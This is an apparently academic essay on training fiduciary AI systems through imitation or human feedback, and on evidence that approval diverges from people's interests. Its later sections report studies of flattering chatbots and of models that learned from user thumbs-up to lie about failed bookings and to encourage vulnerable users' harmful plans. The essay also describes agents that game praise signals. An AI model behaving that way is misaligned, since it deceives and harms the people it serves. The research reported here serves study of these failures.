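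Many fiduciary tasks will not meet the conditions. People often act differently in the same situation, and halving the error in copying such experts can take four times as much data instead of twice as much. The system may also be unable to represent the expert's policy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give the example of a human demonstrator who can sense more than the robot copying them. Similarly, an adviser might act on the worry in a client's voice, which the records leave out. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that under such a mismatch errors can again grow with the length of the task, and that no training objective that adds up losses step by step can fully prevent this. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites newer work that finds a limit on learning from fixed records under such a mismatch even when the task is a single decision.

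The type of action also matters. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions that can take any value in a range, such as how far to turn a wheel. They found that for simple policies the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. More complex policies can avoid this, as can records that cover a wide enough range of situations. Deciding what fraction of a portfolio to hold in bonds is a continuous choice, unlike approving or refusing a withdrawal. The result is about control systems and may not carry over to portfolios, but it is a reason to test a copied investment policy over long periods.

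Experiments on AI agents suggest that compounding error still matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained two small language models to fix real software bugs by copying a larger model. Fine-tuning on the larger model's own trajectories produced success rates of 22.9 and 23.4 per cent on a standard test. A version of DAgger, in which each small model took turns acting with the larger model and the larger model labelled every situation, raised these rates to 27.3 and 29.8 per cent.

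Compounding error is not by itself a reason to learn a reward function instead of copying behaviour, because a designer who has only a fixed set of records faces the problem either way. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the system can't interact further with its environment. Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness of policies learned through inverse reinforcement learning to the practice they get in the environment during training.

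### Copying the principal

All of these bounds compare a copy with the person it copies. If that person is the principal, a system with a perfect score makes the same decisions the principal would have made, including the mistakes.

Centaur shows how well a system can learn to predict people's choices from records of behaviour. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote the experiments out as text. They built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model, to predict the participants' responses. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared.

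Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices, without human choices to guide it. In a game where players choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, it scored 54.12 on average and people scored 52.78, which is equivalent within the researchers' preset margin of three points. In another test, Centaur predicted the choices of human players in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of artificial players with only 35 per cent. Human participants had also struggled with the artificial players, so Centaur reproduced a human weakness.

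Psychologists would count this as success, but a client who invests badly gains nothing from an adviser that invests the same way. Centaur also copies people in general, because its training data contain little information about individual differences and come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. A designer who wanted to copy one client would have far less data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that, even with enough data, an assistant's actions should complement its user's rather than merely predict or replace them.

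However, a system that copies a client does not have to repeat every mistake. Suppose a client has a discount factor of 0.95 and no market risk, and that keeping the pot for ever is worth 20 while spending it is worth 10. The client keeps the pot in seven years out of ten and spends it on a whim in the other three. A policy that copies those frequencies is worth about 11. If the designer has the system always take the client's most common action instead, it keeps the pot for ever, which is worth 20, and so does much better than the client. But if the client spends the pot seven times out of ten, the system spends it at once, which is worth 10, slightly less than the 10.2 from copying the frequencies.

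So a copy can remove occasional slips, but it makes a habitual mistake more consistent. Removing slips can also take a lot of data. Sriraman and colleagues analyse an expert who follows a good policy but at each step has some probability of doing something else. To match the good policy from fixed records, a learner can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the designer knows how often the expert slips and in what way. Long records without a slip are rare, since an expert who slips on average once in twenty steps completes 100 steps without one only about once in 170 attempts. If the learner can ask the expert about situations that the learner itself reaches, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. If the designer doesn't know in what way the expert slips, this guarantee also requires that the slips not be too frequent. Benthall and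 Shekman's worry about biased behaviour therefore applies most strongly to biases that affect most of a person's choices in some kind of situation, because more records or more questions would only confirm them.

### Copying an expert

A designer can avoid the principal's mistakes by having the system copy someone better at the job. The system then depends on what that expert notices. If a whole profession overlooks something, collecting records from more of its members will not correct the omission.

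For example, radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In a group of 4,172 American patients, Black patients reported considerably more knee pain than other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9 per cent of the difference, so most of it seemed to come from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

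Researchers tested this by training a neural network on the same kind of X-rays, with the patients' own pain scores as the target instead of the radiologists' grades. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. The average pain gap in the test group was 10.6 points on a standard scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by 9 per cent, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43 per cent, to 6.1 points. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the grading scale did not cover. A network that had learned to copy the radiologists' grades perfectly would have explained only the same 9 per cent of the gap.

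The results also depended on which patients were in the training data. When the researchers removed all Black patients, the network's predictions accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did. The average was 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included Black patients. Under a simulated rule for knee replacement, using the network's measure of severity instead of the radiologists' would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 per cent.

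The study supports measuring the principal's condition directly when the expert's judgement may be missing part of it. This also applies to designers who learn a reward function, because one fitted to radiologists' grades would miss what the grades miss. The study doesn't show that the network would make better decisions than doctors. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, against 10 per cent for the grades, and the researchers could not test whether using it would improve patients' health. It only predicts pain, so someone would still have to weigh the pain against the risks of surgery. The study also doesn't compare a copied policy with a learned reward function.

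### When copying is a good choice

Foster and colleagues give several practical reasons why imitation is popular. For many tasks, demonstrating what to do is easier than writing down a reward function. The system also doesn't have to explore, meaning try out actions to see what happens, and training is often much more stable than with reinforcement learning. Exploration is hard to reconcile with a duty of care when it means experimenting on patients or with a client's savings.

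A copied policy is also fairly predictable. As long as the situation resembles those in the records, the system will usually do something a person has done before, and an auditor can compare its decisions with the records case by case. A system that maximises a learned reward function may find an action that scores well but nobody anticipated. The advantage of copying is greatest for single decisions, such as whether to flag a payment as suspicious, because errors can't compound over later steps.

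Imitation works particularly well in fields with a settled professional standard. Courts judge a trustee against other prudent trustees, so records of what prudent trustees do are close to the standard the system has to meet. The designer can choose whose decisions to include and leave out any that courts have found improper. A system trained on these records does not copy an inexperienced beneficiary's mistakes, and its designer does not have to put a number on everything a trustee should care about. But the system is tied to current practice, which can turn out to be wrong, as the old preference for long-term bonds did.

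The objection in Benthall and Shekman's footnote is therefore weaker when the system copies carefully chosen experts rather than the principal. The argument that people hire fiduciaries for decisions they handle badly is a reason to distrust the principal's record, but not the record of a fiduciary who handled those decisions well.

### Habits, goals and reasons

Even a good record leaves out why people acted as they did. Suppose a client moves $500 into the same savings account every month. She may be saving for a house, or she may have set up the transfer ten years ago and forgotten about it. Her record is the same in either case, so behavioural cloning produces the same policy, which will go on moving $500 a month. But if the bank then cuts its interest rate to zero, a client who is saving for a house would want her adviser to suggest another account, while one who has forgotten about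 the transfer might want the adviser to ask whether she still needs it.

Experts' records have a similar gap. An adviser may sell losing investments every December to reduce clients' tax bills. If the records omit the clients' tax position, a system trained to copy the adviser learns to sell in December, and may do so for a client with a tax-exempt account, who gains nothing from the sale. Adding the missing facts would solve this problem, but the designer has to know which facts the adviser relied on.

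Language models can partly solve this problem, because a designer can include the adviser's explanations in the training data. A model fine-tuned on them may learn to connect December sales with tax. But people don't always know or disclose their real reasons, and an adviser who sells a fund to earn a commission will probably write down a different reason. A model trained on that record would learn to copy both the sale and the false explanation.

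## Learning from feedback: training a policy on approval and criticism

Suppose a system keeps a client's savings invested for another year, and the client says "good". A designer who wants to train the system on that word has to decide what it means, because each reading leads to a different algorithm. The client may be expressing how much she approves, in which case the system could learn to predict her approval. She may be saying, perhaps mistakenly, that this was the right action. Or she may mean that it was better than what the system usually does.

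A system that treats every "good" as a reward and maximises the total can collect praise without finishing the job. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. When a simulated trainer gave a point for each correct step, an agent that maximised its total points performed badly, because reaching the goal would have ended the supply of points. An adviser trained this way might split one transfer into ten to collect ten approvals from the client.

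### Predicting the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a way for people who cannot program to train a system. A trainer watches the system act and gives it positive or negative signals. The system uses these signals to learn a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest prediction. People need a moment to react, so in fast tasks the designer spreads each signal over the actions of the preceding second or so.

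A TAMER system does not look ahead, because Knox and Stone expect the trainer to do so. The client with the pot of savings would do better in the long run if the system kept it, although spending it brings more at once. The system does what she praises, so if she responds to the immediate pleasure of spending instead of thinking about the future, it spends the pot. The algorithm cannot correct her, so it works best for people with good foresight.

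*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) introduced TAMER+RL, which combines TAMER with a reward function that a programmer has already written. The task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. It loses one point for every time step before it reaches the top. Knox and Stone picked two of the 19 TAMER models that people had trained for this task, the best one and one of typical quality. They tested eight ways of adding each model to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, across 500 attempts at the climb.

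The most effective combination added the predicted approval to the system's own estimate of each action's value when choosing what to do, and cut the weight of the approval by 2 per cent after each attempt. With the typical trainer's model, several combinations did better than either the algorithm or the TAMER model alone, both over all 500 attempts and over the last 100. With the best trainer's model, only two of the eight combinations earned more reward over the 500 attempts than a system that simply followed the model.

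The combination with the least effect used the model to score states instead of actions, and rewarded the car for moving into higher-scoring states. Knox and Stone suggest that approval indicates which action is better in a given situation, but contains little information about which situations are better to be in. However, their trainers may have adapted to a system that ignored such information. If approval is limited in this way more widely, a client's approval could teach a fiduciary system to keep her savings invested without teaching it how much better off she is with ample savings than with none.

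Knox and Stone treated the programmed reward, not human approval, as the goal. They called this reward "flawless by definition", since it defines the task, and human feedback "fundamentally flawed", because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They wanted the influence of the feedback to fade during training so that it would not change which policies were optimal.

### Treating approval as evidence

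Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues' *Policy Shaping* treats "right" and "wrong" as labels that are sometimes incorrect. Its algorithm, Advise, calculates how likely an action is to be the right one given the labels so far.

Suppose that exactly one of two actions, keeping and spending, is right, and that the designer initially considers them equally likely. A trainer says "right" r times and "wrong" w times about keeping. Each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others. If keeping is the right action, the probability of this sequence of labels is C^r (1 − C)^w. If spending is right, the probability is (1 − C)^r C^w. By Bayes' rule, the probability that keeping is right is

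C^r (1 − C)^w / ( C^r (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^r C^w )

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w, and writing Δ for r − w, gives

C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so four "rights" and one "wrong" have the same effect as three "rights". With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, the probability is 0.512/0.520, or about 0.98. With C = 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are. Since one of the two actions must be right, calling spending "wrong" has the same effect as calling keeping "right".

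The system also learns from the programmed reward, and Advise multiplies the probabilities from the reward by those from the feedback. At C = 0.8, each extra "right" multiplies the odds by four, so three extra make the odds from feedback 64 to 1 in favour of keeping. If the odds from the reward are 4 to 1 against keeping, the combined odds are 16 to 1 in favour.

The accuracy C measures how often the labels agree with the optimal action. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the optimal action, and that errors arise only when the system receives a different label from the one the trainer meant to give. If C is above 0.5, such errors cancel out as labels accumulate.

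A client's settled misjudgements do not cancel out over repeated labels. Suppose she judges five kinds of decision equally often. She is always right about four and always wrong about the fifth, when to withdraw savings. Her overall accuracy is 0.8, so the designer sets C to 0.8. After three labels on a withdrawal, the system gives the wrong action a probability of 0.98. After ten, the odds in that action's favour are about a million to one. Withdrawals may well be the kind of decision for which she needs a fiduciary. The designer cannot tell from her labels alone where she is wrong, but a designer who knew could set C below 0.5 for withdrawals, which would make her approval count against an action, or could ask an experienced trustee for the labels instead.

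A practical system would also have to generalise, because a client can't label every situation. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network that extends the labels to similar situations and treats an action's true optimality as a hidden variable underlying the labels. This can save a lot of labelling, but if the client is consistently wrong about withdrawals, it could spread her error to withdrawals she has never judged.

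Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. A program gave the feedback during training, based on the best action in each state, which a person had marked beforehand. The researchers controlled how often the program gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct. They compared Advise with learning from the game's reward alone, with two of the methods from Knox and Stone's 2010 paper, and with reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the game's reward.

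The scores below are shares of the highest possible reward, with the result without feedback counted as 0. When the program correctly labelled every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best alternative scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01 in Pac-Man, so the poor labels did almost no harm. The three alternatives scored between −0.33 and −2.87, which is worse than ignoring the feedback. When the program labelled half the actions with 80 per cent accuracy, however, one of Knox and Stone's methods scored 0.25 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.13 for Advise.

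In these comparisons the researchers gave Advise the correct value of C, which a designer would not know for a real client. When they instead set C to 0.55 in a separate test where the true value was 0.8, the feedback made almost no difference. Setting C to 1 sped up learning in both games, though they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. The program made its errors at random, so none of these tests covers a trainer who is consistently wrong about one kind of decision.

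### Praise for improvement

TAMER and Advise both rely on feedback meaning the same thing throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it changes as the system improves, and they built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. They interpret feedback as the *advantage* of an action over the system's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a and then following the policy, and V^π(s) is the expected value of following the policy from the start. Suppose a client's money would be worth 10 to her in cash, 15 in a bond fund and 20 in a balanced fund. If the system almost always chooses cash, choosing the bond fund has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the system has learned to choose the balanced fund, choosing the bond fund has an advantage of about −5 and deserves criticism.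 Choosing the balanced fund then has an advantage of about 0, so a trainer can stop praising it.

COACH uses the feedback f to adjust the policy's parameters, θ, without fitting a model of the trainer:

Δθ = α ∇π(s, a) f / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the system taking some actions, and so getting feedback on them, more often than others. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. To give exactly this feedback, a trainer would have to know the system's policy, but in practice trainers estimate the policy from what they see the system do.

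To test whether people give feedback like this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

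Participants gave the first step of the third round an average rating of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So people praised or criticised the same action depending on what the dog had done before. The advantage explains the praise for the dog that improved, but not all the ratings. A dog that carries on as before has an advantage of zero, so participants should have rated the alright dogs neutrally. They should also have criticised the good dogs, which had got worse, more than the alright ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants may have been comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past.

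Early praise can therefore mislead a fiduciary system. A client who has just left a terrible adviser may call the bond fund "right" ten times because it is an improvement. Under the formula for Advise, she would have to call it "wrong" ten times to cancel those labels, even if she knew all along that the balanced fund was better.

TAMER can also abandon a correct behaviour after the trainer rewards it. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it moved forward. One reward was less than the model had predicted for staying still, so that prediction fell below the one for moving forward. COACH does not have this problem, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. It also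 learned all five behaviours the researchers tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which kind of feedback suited COACH.

In simulations on a grid, the best algorithm depended on the kind of feedback. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the trainer rewarded correct actions regardless of the current policy. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and in 29 per cent of the runs TAMER never improved. A designer therefore has to find out how trainers actually give feedback. Benthall and Shekman make a similar point about learning from stated preferences, citing a study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which the results of training depended on how people understood their relationship with the robot.

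### Between a policy and a reward function

TAMER has features of both the direct route and the reward-based one. Its model gives a number for each action in each state, as a reward function does, but the system uses the numbers only to pick the next action.

Surveys disagree about how to classify such methods. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) groups them by the part of the learning system that the feedback changes. Its table lists Policy Shaping and COACH under the policy, Knox and Stone's 2010 paper under the value function, a robot trained with TAMER under exploration, and a later version of COACH under the reward function. The survey's text contradicts the table by describing right-or-wrong criticism, the kind used in Policy Shaping, as a guide to exploration.

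*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies methods by what they do to the task reward. A method can add to the reward, replace it, redistribute it, or leave it unchanged and influence something else, such as the choice of actions. Knox and Stone's eight combinations are spread across more than one of these classes. One adds predicted approval to the reward, while the most effective one leaves the reward unchanged. An advantage signal of the kind COACH uses does not count as a reward in this scheme.

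For a fiduciary, it matters more whether the system can adapt when circumstances change. If the market becomes so risky that the client would do better to spend the pot, a designer with a reward function can enter the new risk and recompute the policy. A TAMER model trained in the calmer market still predicts praise for keeping the pot, because the client's praise depended on what she expected to happen, so the designer has to ask her for new feedback. The same is true of the labels in Advise and of a policy trained with COACH, so in this respect TAMER belongs to the direct route.

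A designer could move TAMER to the reward-based route by having the system plan ahead to maximise total predicted approval. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, Knox and Stone later tried this, but it requires a model of the environment and special rules for how a task ends. The system could also collect more approval by prolonging a task, so the designer again has to prevent this.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published *Policy Shaping*, questioned whether Advise avoids turning feedback into values, since it counts the labels. Advise produces a number for each action, but the number measures confidence that the action is right, not how much is at stake. A margin of three labels gives the same 98 per cent confidence whether a mistake would cost the client $50 or all her savings. A prudent trustee might act on that confidence in the first case and ask for advice in the second.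 To tell these cases apart, the system needs a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the client.

### The papers cited in footnote 16

Benthall and Shekman cite Griffith and colleagues and Knox and Stone as evidence that training a policy directly has sometimes worked better than training a reward function. The two papers support a narrower claim. Both started with a reward function written by a programmer and used feedback to help the system learn a good policy for it. Neither paper compared a policy trained only on feedback with one optimised for a reward function learned from the same feedback.

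Knox and Stone's experiments provide evidence about how to use feedback when a reward function already exists. Using predicted approval to influence the choice of actions worked best, though adding it to the reward also beat the standard algorithm. *Policy Shaping* goes further and does not convert feedback into a reward at all. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) cites the 2010 paper as showing that criticism is more efficient as information about the policy than as a reward. Benthall and Shekman may have read it the same way.

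Success in both papers meant a higher score in a simulated task. The trainers had no stake in whether the car climbed the hill, and nobody measured whether the training made anyone better off. The results therefore cannot show whether feedback serves a principal's best interests. Benthall and Shekman don't claim otherwise, and they object to the method on other grounds.

Those grounds do not fully apply to the systems in the two papers. A directly trained policy can be expected to match what people approve of only if nothing else influences the training, and in both papers the programmed reward also influences it. In Knox and Stone's best method, the influence of approval fades, so a poor trainer should mainly slow the system down. Advise has no built-in fading, and many mistaken labels could outweigh what the system learns from the reward.

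A fiduciary's designer could use feedback in the same supporting role. For a trust, the reward might be risk-adjusted return, and experienced trustees could criticise the system's actions during training to steer it away from expensive mistakes. Knox and Stone give the harm from such mistakes, including financial loss and injury, as a reason to use human trainers. The trustees' feedback would help the system learn without defining what is good for the beneficiaries. But this only works if the designer already has a suitable reward function. Risk-adjusted return may be good enough for a simple trust, but no programmer can write down in advance what a particular patient or client cares about.

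## How well behaviour and approval match a person's interests

Premise 3 of the argument against direct training is that what people do and approve of differs from their best interests, most of all where they need a fiduciary. Evidence on this comes from social media feeds and from chatbots that give personal advice.

The researchers who collected this evidence could not observe anyone's best interests directly, so they compared behaviour or approval with another measure, such as what users said they wanted, whether a purchase met the buyer's requirements, or whether a user later expressed regret. A gap between the two supports premise 3 only if the second measure is closer to the person's interests than behaviour or approval is.

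### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who took this as a sign of enjoyment would refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host only wants to please the guest, so the mistake doesn't come from a conflict of interest, and a perfectly loyal fiduciary system could make it too.

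Their model applies this to an online platform that shows a user one item after another. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and four quantities describe what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
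- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, the user goes on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Without the impulsive self, the user would look at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v̄ − W from each. Longer sessions would mean a happier user, and the platform could safely aim for them. With the impulsive self, the user carries on after having had enough, until an item fails to appeal. That adds p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. The model's assumptions therefore give

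average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p)

Suppose v̄ = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The average session is 11 items long and worth 4 to the user. If the platform makes its items more tempting, so that p rises to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 14 items but their value falls to 1. If the platform instead finds better material, so that the reflective self wants 13 items on average rather than 10, sessions also lengthen to 14 items, but their value rises to 5.5. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish the two changes.

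If the platform keeps making items more tempting, sessions are 15 items long and worth nothing to the user when p reaches five sixths. Beyond that point, the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

The model is theoretical and involved no training, but it applies to both routes. A policy that copied the guest would eat the chips, and a reward function fitted on the assumption that people choose what they want would give chips a high score. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could do better by building the two selves into its model of the user and adding even a small amount of other data. They stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That is plausible for chips, but an adviser has to make the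 same judgement about the gambler who withdraws his savings on Fridays.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

If people's behaviour online is partly impulsive, they should tend to say they don't want some of what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X), which then ordered each user's feed by predicting how the user would engage with a tweet, for example by replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes.

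In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Each user then read these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets in the ranked feed were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets their behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

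These differences are modest, and the small overall preference for the ranked feed suggests that engagement is a poor guide on some subjects and a tolerable one on others. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is very different from scrolling through a feed.

The researchers built a third feed from stated preferences, using the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the participant's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. If hearing from political opponents is good for people, a feed built on stated preferences could serve them worse in that respect.

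Milli and colleagues audited a system they had not trained. It predicted a user's response to each tweet and ranked the tweets by those predictions, which makes it more like a reward model fitted to behaviour than a policy that copies behaviour.

### Approval of flattering advice

People like to hear that they are right, so they may approve of an answer that doesn't serve their interests, even though rating it, unlike much behaviour, at least requires them to stop and judge. Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much.

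Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. The study included 2,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the person had, but the models took the user's side in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

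Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the outsiders. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

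After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. People trusted advice they were told came from an AI less than advice they were told came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

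These experiments show that people can prefer advice that makes their judgement worse, at least if the outsiders were right about the imagined disputes. The live conversations are weaker evidence, because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Willingness to make amends is also not always in the participant's interest, since some relationships are better ended than repaired. The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral answers, readers often took them as support.

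In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) agreed that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questioned the human baseline. People flatter each other too, as Meng says in a passage quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, and highly rated comments on the internet may not resemble ordinary conversation. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play. They had used the judgements of strangers with no stake in the dispute, which is what someone looking for a neutral opinion would want. This baseline seems about right for a fiduciary adviser, because a client can get sympathy from friends but needs the adviser to point out a bad plan.

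Cheng and colleagues did not train any models on the ratings, but companies do use such ratings in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. This failure belongs to the reward-based route because the ratings were used as part of the reward.

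Flattery can do the most harm in medical decisions. Sen, in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, describes a study in *Nature* of five models that researchers had trained to sound warmer. The warmer models did worse on medical knowledge and were more likely to endorse false beliefs. Sen also reports an October 2026 lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with severe epilepsy allege that ChatGPT kept reassuring her as she cut down her medication. She died in February. OpenAI says she had used an older version of ChatGPT, and the courts have not yet decided who, if anyone, is responsible.

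### How users rated real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate the advice they get in everyday use, which experiments with recruited participants don't show. They used records from Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead users to believe false things, adopt the AI's value judgements in place of their own, or hand over personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

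An automated classifier found that severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health. In one typical pattern, users asked for complete messages to a partner or ex-partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

To study approval, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

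The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Users who had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgements gave a much smaller share of thumbs-up than average, and many expressed regret. One wrote of a message the AI had drafted, "it wasn't me". But users who had taken on false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of them showed no regret. So approval fell when people noticed that something had gone wrong, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot.

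This evidence is only observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, the people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The high ratings could also reflect a sincere wish to let someone else decide, which is not always a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues also tested an existing reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the batches grew. The reward model therefore didn't favour such answers as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably steer away from them either. The researchers trained no models themselves and had no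 directly trained policy for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether this result was due to better data or to the use of a reward model.

### Training a policy on thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on approval, with no reward model. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The KTO algorithm then made the model more likely to give answers like the approved ones and less likely to give answers like the disapproved ones.

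One set of simulated users wanted help booking a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Another set talked about a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training.

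The researchers then made the conversations about temptation more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The users who rewarded encouragement had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied on the chatbot too much. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. That policy earns the most approval because it gives each group what that group rewards.

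Someone testing the average quality of such a system might notice nothing wrong, since 98 users in 100 get good advice. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A good average does not excuse a fiduciary system that gives some clients bad advice, because it owes its duty to each client separately.

Fixing the problem during training was difficult. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

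Because all the users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward, the study cannot show how many real people approve of harmful advice, but it does show that a small number could be enough for a model to learn to give it. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the feedback rather than the training algorithm, and saw similar results in early experiments with another algorithm. They expect that a more powerful method would exploit the same weakness more effectively.

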